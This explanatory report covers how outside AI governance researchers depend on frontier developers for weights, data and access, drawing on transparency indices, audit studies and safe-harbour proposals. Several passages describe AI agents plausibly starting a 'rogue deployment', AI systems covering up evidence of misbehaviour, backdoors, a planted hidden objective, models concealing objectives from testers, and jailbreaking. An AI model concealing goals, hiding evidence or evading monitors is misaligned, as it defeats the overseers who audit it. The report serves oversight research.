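# How independent AI governance research depends on frontier developers for data and model access

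## What outside researchers need and what developers hold

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Technical AI governance means doing technical analysis and building tools to inform or carry out the governance of AI. Someone in this field might measure how much computation went into a model, or test a company's claim that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Some of these researchers work for the developers, and others work at universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies. Researchers are usually called independent if they do not work for the developer they study. That developer holds most of the facts they need and, in most cases, decides whether to share them.

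Nobody has settled what developers should give outside researchers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, assessed the risks inside four developers in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stood by its conclusions but asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public in future assessments.

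### What the companies hold, and which questions depend on it

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. With the weights, a researcher can look for dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Such abilities matter to a government deciding whether a release needs restrictions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the public disclosures of 13 companies. Five (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) let anyone download the weights of what was then their flagship model.

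Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, so regulators and outside watchdogs need to know whether a model exceeds that number. Only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells models to businesses, published a figure for the final training run, and neither competes to build the largest models. Wan and colleagues point out that the models that probably used the most compute, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, come from the developers that disclose the least about it. Anyone who wants to check how much a company really spends on safety would also need to know how it divides compute between teams.

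Information about training data and methods helps answer copyright questions and determine whether a test score is meaningful. A legislator who reads that a model passed a medical exam cannot tell whether the exam questions were in the training data. None of the 13 companies published a measurement of that overlap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who knows how much of the data dealt with dual-use subjects (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) can anticipate which dangerous skills the model may have learned and design tests for them.

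Developers also keep some models for internal use only. Whether AI is speeding up AI research depends largely on these models, so researchers studying that question need access to them and some record of how staff use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools) running inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents operating on their own without people knowing. Tests on public products could hardly have supported that conclusion, because it depends on permissions and monitoring that exist only inside the companies.

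An economist studying how AI affects jobs needs data on which occupations use a model, for which tasks, and whether people hand over the whole task or ask for help with part of it. No company in the comparison gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, though Anthropic had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. IBM and Writer told the researchers that they lack information about how intensively their business customers use the models and for what, so those customers, rather than the developers, hold some of the missing data.

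Safety test results can help show whether a model was fit for release by the company's own standard. Four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Even published results may not show whether a model met the standard. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its biological-risk tests of o1-preview, a 2024 model, but could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. One attempt to fix this is STREAM, a standard for what companies should report to show that their tests were rigorous. METR staff contributed to STREAM, which so far covers chemical and biological weapons, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

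Incident logs are the records a company keeps when something goes wrong. To explain why an agent misbehaved, an investigator has to reconstruct what instructions it had, which systems it could reach and what it did in what order, and would ideally run the same model again in the same situation. A July 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* covers the questions such an outside investigation should answer and the access it might require. In an October 2026 post on the same list, METR argues that as AI systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. An outsider who receives a log therefore also needs some reason to believe it is complete.

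### Levels of access

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into three choices that a developer makes: which aspect of the model to share (weights, code, training data, outputs), what people may do with it (sample from it, inspect it, fine-tune it, modify it), and who gets it, from the company's own staff to the general public. Most discussion of outside research concerns how deep into the model the access goes, and researchers commonly use three terms for this.

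With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs to a model and sees only the outputs. She might ask a chatbot a thousand questions about pathogens and count the refusals, but she cannot easily tell whether the model refused because it lacked the knowledge or because a safety filter blocked the answer.

Grey-box access adds some information beyond the output, such as token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it might write next. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 500 attempts. A black-box tester has to ask many hundreds of times to estimate that rate, while a tester who can see the probabilities can estimate it far more directly. A model's raw written reasoning is harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues put it in the black-box group because it is text the model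 produces, but it fits better under grey-box access because a developer can share the answer and withhold the reasoning.

White-box access covers a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A researcher with this access can change the activations partway through and see whether the model shows an ability that ordinary questioning did not reveal.

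Model information consists of facts about a model that researchers cannot learn by using it. Charnock and colleagues sort it into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures, and describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For training data, minimal disclosure is a list of excluded topics and sources. Substantial disclosure adds the share of the data that contains dual-use material, and comprehensive disclosure adds the full composition, the filtering process and a controlled way to search the dataset. Developers can also disclose very little. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful, but an evaluator could not learn from it what those results were.

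Researchers can have deep access to a model and still lack information about how it was built or how people use it. An open-weight model gives white-box access to everyone, since anyone can download, run and inspect its weights, but its developer may disclose almost nothing about how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full release is possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. Kembery and colleagues observe that open weights can even reduce what anyone knows about use, because nobody has an overview of what people do with a model once they run copies on their own machines.

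### How disclosure has changed

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4, then its strongest model. The report gave test scores and discussed risks, but it left out the model's size, the hardware and compute used, and how the company had built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models for these omissions.

In October 2023, a group of researchers, mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores the transparency of companies that develop foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many uses. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leads, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies in the field were becoming less transparent.

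It is a checklist of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern the resources that go into a model ("upstream"), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use ("downstream"). One upstream indicator is whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run. Two team members separately score every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft score and can correct it or disclose more, which in 2025 raised the average score by almost ten points.

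| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest | Weakest areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material found by the researchers | 37 | 54 | Training data, data labour, compute, risks and mitigations, feedback, downstream impact |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 | Upstream resources as a whole (46 per cent of points) |
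| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the researchers | 41 | 95 | Data properties (15 per cent), usage data (25), compute (26), impact (29) |

The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news article from 13 October, describes the Index as in its third edition and reports the 2025 scores.

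Changes in the index's average score partly reflect changes in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the first edition's indicators but asked companies to write reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 came from this request. The 2025 edition introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter, so nobody can say how much of the fall from 58 to 41 reflects a change in the companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* includes that caveat with the figures but not in the headline. Companies that write their own reports also score considerably higher, and Mistral, whose score dropped 37 points, submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

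Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had previously disclosed are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Fewer companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, described the stages of training and what each was for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

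Companies have scored poorly on training data and compute since the first edition, and these are among the hardest facts for researchers to learn by using the model. The scores need careful reading, though. A company earns the point for information it does not have if it says so and names the party that does, which may be part of why Writer scored 100 per cent on usage data. The Index also covers only public statements about one released flagship model per company, so it leaves out internal-only models and anything a developer shares privately. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta finished last in 2025 and OpenAI second-last, yet both gave METR access to internal models a few months later. A company can disclose less to the public while giving a few chosen outsiders more access, and a public score will reflect only the first change.

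### Why developers withhold, and how far each reason reaches

Developers seldom justify their silence item by item, so much of the account of their motives comes from researchers looking in from outside.

Trade secrecy is the broadest reason for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their computing infrastructure, on which they have spent enormous sums, as their main competitive edge. A rival could also copy how a company filters its data or builds the software that lets a model act as an agent. Even with grey-box access, an outsider can work out some details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for totals. A competitor can learn from a FLOP count how big the training run was, but very little about how to repeat it. IBM earned every upstream point, and both IBM and Writer published what their models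 cost to build, roughly $10 million and $7–8 million. But models built for these sums are small, and a company that trains small models gives away less by being open than a frontier developer would.

The need to keep information from competitors is a stronger reason against publishing it than against showing it to a vetted researcher. Charnock and colleagues list protections commonly used in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. They concede that an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time that a company may not have.

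The security argument is strongest for the weights, which a thief could run without any safeguards, and for the details of the safeguards themselves. A list of prompts that defeat a safety filter, for example, could be misused. It is also reasonable to worry about the researchers' own defences. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems; it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Security does not explain why a company would withhold the size of its training data, its carbon emissions or the names of the outside firms that tested its model. Companies can also discuss security itself without giving details. Eight of the 13 companies described in general terms how they protect their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.

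User privacy is a good reason not to hand over conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and families, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. Counts, such as the number of users in each country or the share of requests about programming, identify nobody if the groups are large, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. Anthropic's published analysis of a million conversations suggests that a developer can describe usage in aggregate without releasing the conversations. Privacy has no bearing on compute or the results of safety tests.

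Legal exposure probably explains much of developers' silence about training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and any company that lists its sources may be helping the next plaintiff. Disclosing risks also creates legal exposure, because a customer who suffers harm can cite the disclosure as evidence that the company knew. Wan and colleagues think this helps explain why companies report less about risks than about capabilities, which help sell the product. Keeping safeguard details from attackers protects the public, and keeping conversations private protects users, but silence about possible infringement protects the company, sometimes at the expense of people with a claim against it.

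These pressures all affect every developer to some degree, yet IBM scored 95 while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is mostly a matter of organisational choice. That seems right but incomplete, because the choice tends to depend on who the developer sells to. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk of any model they build into their products and so have reason to ask how it was made. However, one company that declined to take part in 2025 told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business focused on enterprise customers.

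## How much access changes what researchers can conclude

When a developer withholds access, some research never happens and some reaches weaker conclusions. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied which research is affected. (Structured access means letting selected outsiders use a model in a controlled way, usually through an online interface, without giving them its weights.) They collected safety papers that five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published since 2020, added papers that cited these, and removed the less relevant ones, which left 66. For each paper, they recorded the field, the models studied and the kind of access the researchers had. They also interviewed 12 researchers to learn about projects that people gave up and never published.

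### Projects dropped and conclusions weakened

Access differed sharply between company and academic researchers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those used only models that their own organisation had built. Academics wrote 18, of which ten used openly available models and five used an API, the interface through which a program sends a model inputs and receives its outputs. Access also varied with the subject. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models relied on an API alone, but none of the 19 on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how a model works internally) did. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning (training an existing model further), and the APIs of the time offered little fine-tuning. The search began with company publications, so the sample probably contains a larger share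 of company research than the field as a whole.

Seven interviewees, all at universities, reported that access often decides whether a project goes ahead. One wanted to study how a model's behaviour changes in response to fine-tuning, but had no practical way to fine-tune a large model because the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Seven of the 12 interviewees also brought up emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in small ones. One gave the example of variable binding, where a user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses x and y in their place. GPT-4 managed this easily but the open models struggled, so they were of little use for studying how models do it. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2023, so this obstacle has probably gone, but the same problem will arise with any ability that only the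 newest closed models have.

Other projects went ahead but suffered from a lack of information about models, which eight interviewees complained about. For example, a researcher who finds a worrying behaviour in a model trained with human feedback can't tell, without seeing the data, whether the model copied the behaviour from its training data or generalised from the feedback in a way nobody intended. Bucknall and Trager found similar problems in published research. One author assumed that a model's developer had used human feedback, offered explanations that relied on this, and learned from several credible sources after publication that the assumption was false. Another team left a comparison between two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and GPT-3, out of an experiment because it could not establish how their training differed. A brief description of the training from the developer would probably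 have helped these researchers more than access to the model weights.

Some interviewees had fewer complaints. Researchers who evaluate models thought they could still learn a lot by sending inputs and reading outputs, although running enough queries for a statistically significant result could strain a university budget. Interpretability researchers needed deeper access than anyone else, but in 2023 their methods worked mostly on small models, so lacking access to large ones limited them less than one might expect.

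### The case against black-box audits

An audit is a systematic check of a system against criteria fixed in advance. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access and a little documentation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough for anyone to audit the models rigorously.

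A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works reasonably well for common faults but badly for rare ones. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger, so an auditor who never enters the trigger won't see it. The results also depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

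An auditor with white-box access can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. She can then calculate which change would make a harmful answer more likely, rather than trying prompts one after another. She can also fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden. If the model withstands these stronger attacks, she has more reason to trust it than if it had withstood only prompts.

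Casper and colleagues argue separately for giving auditors information about a model, which they call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who finds a bias in a model needs the training data to trace its source, and the company's own test results can show her where to look next. They also want every auditor to report what access she had, since a reader can't interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing how thoroughly the auditor was able to look for them.

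While lobbying the EU on a draft of its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It may have some merit for source code, because the code that runs a model reveals little about what the model has learned, but that is not a reason to deny auditors access to the weights or activations.

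Black-box tests are weakest at showing a regulator that something is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one, and more queries won't distinguish them as long as the concealment holds. Showing that a model can do something dangerous is much easier because one clear success is enough, and Seth and Sankarapu accept black-box evidence for that purpose and for measuring bias. They consider interpretability necessary for verifying the most serious safety claims but not yet mature enough to do so alone.

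In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access, but they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. They treat it as the minimum that every auditor should get, and they concede that it can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Its main advantage is that it provides direct evidence about the system. Skewed answers prove that a model is skewed, which a skewed training dataset can't do. Black-box audits are also cheap enough to repeat, and they still work when a company changes how it builds its models. Cen and Alur think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because someone with many systems to check can't design a new method for each.

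Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that a hiring system treats men and women alike, and decides how often she is willing to raise a false alarm. From these she can calculate how much evidence she needs to overturn the presumption, and therefore how much access. The choice of presumption matters because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. A company gains by limiting auditors' access if the law presumes its model safe, but has a reason to grant access if it must prove the model safe.

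### A hidden objective planted in a model

Researchers can test these arguments by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in 2025. One team prepared a model with a hidden objective, and other teams, who did not know what it was, tried to uncover it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that auditors with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only use an API failed. Seth and Sankarapu add that the successful teams had interpretability tools.

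This is good evidence that access can decide whether an audit succeeds. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which made the difference. A team with an API and the training data might have done just as well. Only one team had API access alone, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The objective was also artificial, and a real one could arise unintentionally and leave fewer traces in the data. Finally, the teams had reason to think there was an objective to find, while a working auditor who finds nothing has to decide whether one exists.

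### Measuring what each resource is worth

The game compared a lot of access with very little. Goyal and colleagues asked what each additional level of access adds, and whether an auditor could make up for missing access with more queries or computing power.

The researchers use a probe, a small neural network, as the auditor in their experiments. The probe receives whatever an auditor would be allowed to see of the model under test and judges, for example, whether a reply is a lie. The researchers train it on examples with known answers and then score it on new ones.

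They vary three resources:

- Access (ℓ) starts with the model's output. The next step adds its probabilities or raw score, and later steps add its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, beginning with those nearest the output.
- Data (n) is the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with the model.
- Compute (p) is the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

For every combination of the three resources, they train probes of different designs using only those resources and record the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with the same P form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve passes through one point with much access and few queries and another with little access and many queries, an auditor with less access could do equally well by making more queries. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score.

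The fairness task asks how differently a classifier treats two groups. The quantity to estimate is the gap between the average prediction for one group and the average for the other:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with a wide range of gaps, and had a probe estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. They measured the probe's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, raising the number of queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the probe more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which an auditor can already see. The result also supports Cen and Alur's argument as it applies to bias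 audits, such as those New York City requires for automated hiring tools.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application that the model would reject, and the developer might send back the answer to a similar application that it would accept. The probe is used to detect whether the response belongs to the query. Its score is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05, bringing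 it to roughly 0.69. That average includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data hardly helped.

These numbers depend on how cleverly the developer cheats. The researchers also tested a developer that swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases, with raw scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the swap almost perfectly. A more determined developer could also fake the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing an answer, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to catch it.

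The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt, which the probe did not see, told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A user then asked whether a statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally judges correctly. Adding one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, to the probe's input raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

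More data helped most when the probe had no access to hidden layers, so in that case researchers could substitute data for access. The table shows average AUROCs for the largest probe.

| Model | Text and token probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
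| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, the probe needs 3,000 transcripts to reach 0.883 without hidden layers, but only 180 to reach 0.884 with one hidden layer. For that level of accuracy, a company that refused to show any activations could in principle give the auditor about 17 times as much data instead. But with the layer and all 3,000 transcripts, the probe scores 0.961, which it doesn't reach without the layer on any amount of data in the experiment. On Gemma, the probe does about as well with 3,000 transcripts and no layer as it does with 100 transcripts and the layer. On Qwen it does much worse with the 3,000, so a rule about access based on Gemma would be wrong for Qwen.

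These results are for the type of lie the probe was trained on. When Goyal and colleagues gave the probe full access and the most data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 on that type to 0.67 on others. In one test, models gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. More access made the probe worse on this test, lowering its score from 0.57 with token probabilities to 0.49 with every layer on Llama, and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral. In another test, models described their own character falsely, and full access raised the score from 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama and from 0.65 to 0.79 on Gemma.

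A third test, in which models falsely denied knowing an answer, shows that a good score can mislead. The probe scored 0.87 on Qwen, but 0.62 when the researchers looked only at replies that denied knowledge, honestly or not. It had probably learned to recognise denials more than lies.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that methods for detecting deception already exist and that independent auditors lack only the access to run them. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The poor results on unfamiliar lies give reason to doubt that such figures would hold for a kind of deception nobody has labelled yet.

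The experiments support only limited conclusions. Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third uses benchmark conversations with open-weight models that stand in for closed ones. The simulated auditor can't choose its next question based on the last answer, read internal documents or talk to staff. But it does get labelled examples, whereas no real auditor has a reliable list of a frontier model's lies. Each score is only a lower bound, because a better method might get more out of the same resources. The failure of black-box probes in the manipulation task therefore doesn't prove that every black-box auditor would fail. Someone who could question a single classifier extensively might learn to imitate it and notice the answers that didn't fit.

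### Access levels, and whether more is always better

Companies and regulators need something simpler than level curves when they negotiate access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these, using their three grades of model information.

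| Level | Access to the model | Model information | Term in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

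The code does not define its terms this way, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to shift over time. They also count the length of an evaluation as part of access. Evaluators may get less than a week before a release or more than 20 working days, and those with more time can fix faulty tests and rerun them. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one the model doesn't have.

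The access levels are based on the assumption that deeper access improves evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate risk assessments. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues only partly support this. An auditor estimating a fairness gap would lose very little by having only AL1 access, as long as she could make plenty of queries. To detect familiar lies, she would need activations from one hidden layer but would gain little from the others. AL2 might be enough for this, because Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of activations as grey-box access, although activations usually count as white-box. Access to the layer furthest from the output added much only in the manipulation task.

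More access made the audit worse for the multiple-choice lies, even though an auditor can in principle ignore anything she is shown. The probes got worse because they had learned patterns from the hidden layers that held for one kind of lie but not for another, and nothing in their training could have revealed the difference. A human auditor could make the same mistake by trusting a lie detector that she had tried on only one kind of lie. She would need varied examples to test it on, and a company doesn't supply those just by giving her access to its model's activations.

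A company could also read too much into the diminishing returns. Goyal and colleagues measured the value of reading activations. They did not test computing gradients, altering activations or fine-tuning the model, which are the abilities Casper and colleagues most want from white-box access. They also list weights and training data as extensions for future work, and the successful auditors in the hidden-objective game had both. The finding that a fifth hidden layer adds almost nothing is therefore a fair reason to withhold that layer, but a poor reason to refuse fine-tuning or access to the training data.

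Goyal and colleagues would prefer rules that specify a combination of access, data and compute for each purpose, rather than only a level of access. Rules could also specify how much information about the model researchers receive. Under the three levels, this information increases with access to the model, but several of the researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed mainly wanted to know how a developer had trained a model they could already query. Black-box access with comprehensive information would have suited them well, but none of the three levels provides that combination. Companies might also agree to it more readily, since they would not have to expose any weights or activations.

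## Research through public products and researcher access programmes

Researchers can study a closed model through the products its developer sells to the public. They can use a chatbot account as any customer would, or use an API key to run thousands of queries automatically. This access is mostly black-box, but it is enough for a good deal of useful work. Outside researchers have shown that safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language with little training text, and that customers can remove safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites such findings as evidence that outsiders find faults before those faults cause serious harm. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) However, the work depends on an account that the company can close and a product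 that it can change.

### What can stop the work

A company's terms of service bind customers to its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with its models. These policies generally forbid asking for hate speech or help with weapons, as well as jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). A researcher testing whether a model will produce such material has to ask for it, which breaks the rules. The company may then close her account or sue her.

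Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney suspended the most accounts. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so others cannot check how common this was. In one public case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also wrote in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

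The rules probably do more harm by deterring people from attempting research. Some researchers study milder problems than they otherwise would, for example by testing text rather than disturbing images. Others wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, or share their results only with close contacts. Longpre et al. gathered these accounts from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. The sample also suggests that the rules deterred researchers unevenly, since OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

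Even a researcher whose account is safe needs the model to stay the same. Suppose she measures how often a chatbot refuses medical questions, then repeats the test six months later with reworded questions and finds that the refusal rate has doubled. If the company may have updated the model under the same name, she can't tell whether the new wording or the update caused the increase. Once the company retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on it.

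Developers release new model versions quickly compared with the pace of academic publishing. In October 2025, the sample code in Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* used Gemini 2.0 Flash. By June 2026, according to a copy of the page on Tech Dev Notes (2026), it used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) offers a partial remedy by providing a form for requesting certain retired models. Anthropic grants access to these models only in special cases and charges the standard price.

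Hidden filters make results harder to interpret, because a study of refusals may measure a separate filter, or an interface that cuts off replies, rather than the model. Companies that sell closed models also rarely offer the base model, the version before the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so researchers usually can't compare the two versions to see what that training changed.

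Researchers therefore often have to choose between a product that millions of people use and a model they can examine properly. In 2024, most of the red teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of targeted OpenAI's models, which were capable and widely used, or Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking account suspension. Other companies' products received less scrutiny, but not because anyone had shown them to be safer.

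### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies give researchers who test their systems in good faith a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a usage policy prohibits, not only traditional security flaws such as a way into someone else's account.

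The legal safe harbour addresses two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who circumvent technical protections on copyrighted works. Under the safe harbour, a company would declare good-faith research authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and agree to make known that a researcher had acted in good faith if someone else sued her. The legal risk is real, because OpenAI had argued in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

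In return, the researcher would follow published rules. She would test only the systems the company had listed, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Whether she had acted in good faith would depend on her conduct, which she could defend in court, and not on the company's sole discretion. But the company's promise would cover only civil claims. Generating some kinds of image is a crime in some places whatever the purpose, and only a government can offer protection from prosecution.

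A company that had promised not to sue a researcher could still suspend her account, leaving her unable to continue any of her work. Under the technical safe harbour, a company would commit to avoid penalising accounts used for good-faith research, to hear appeals, and to restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. The company would also have to run an access programme with independent review and could not reject research for being against its interests.

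Developers have difficulty telling researchers from attackers because both may send exactly the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university, non-profit or public body could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Companies unwilling to delegate the choice could instead publish their criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and give reasons for each decision. Delegation would protect researchers' independence better, but only if the companies did not also handpick the few institutions allowed to vet researchers.

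One objection is that malicious users would pose as researchers. The legal promise has a good safeguard against this, because anyone who breaks the rules loses the protection and a court can examine what they did. The safeguard is weaker for suspensions, because a later finding of bad faith can't take back working weapon instructions that a model has already given a user. Checking people in advance therefore makes more sense for the most dangerous subjects than for research into bias or copyright, where a company could safely rely on appeals.

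An open letter in March 2024 asked companies for two protections, a legal safe harbour and the use of independent reviewers to decide on researchers' applications, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025).

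### What companies have adopted

For the 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security work, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. The reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

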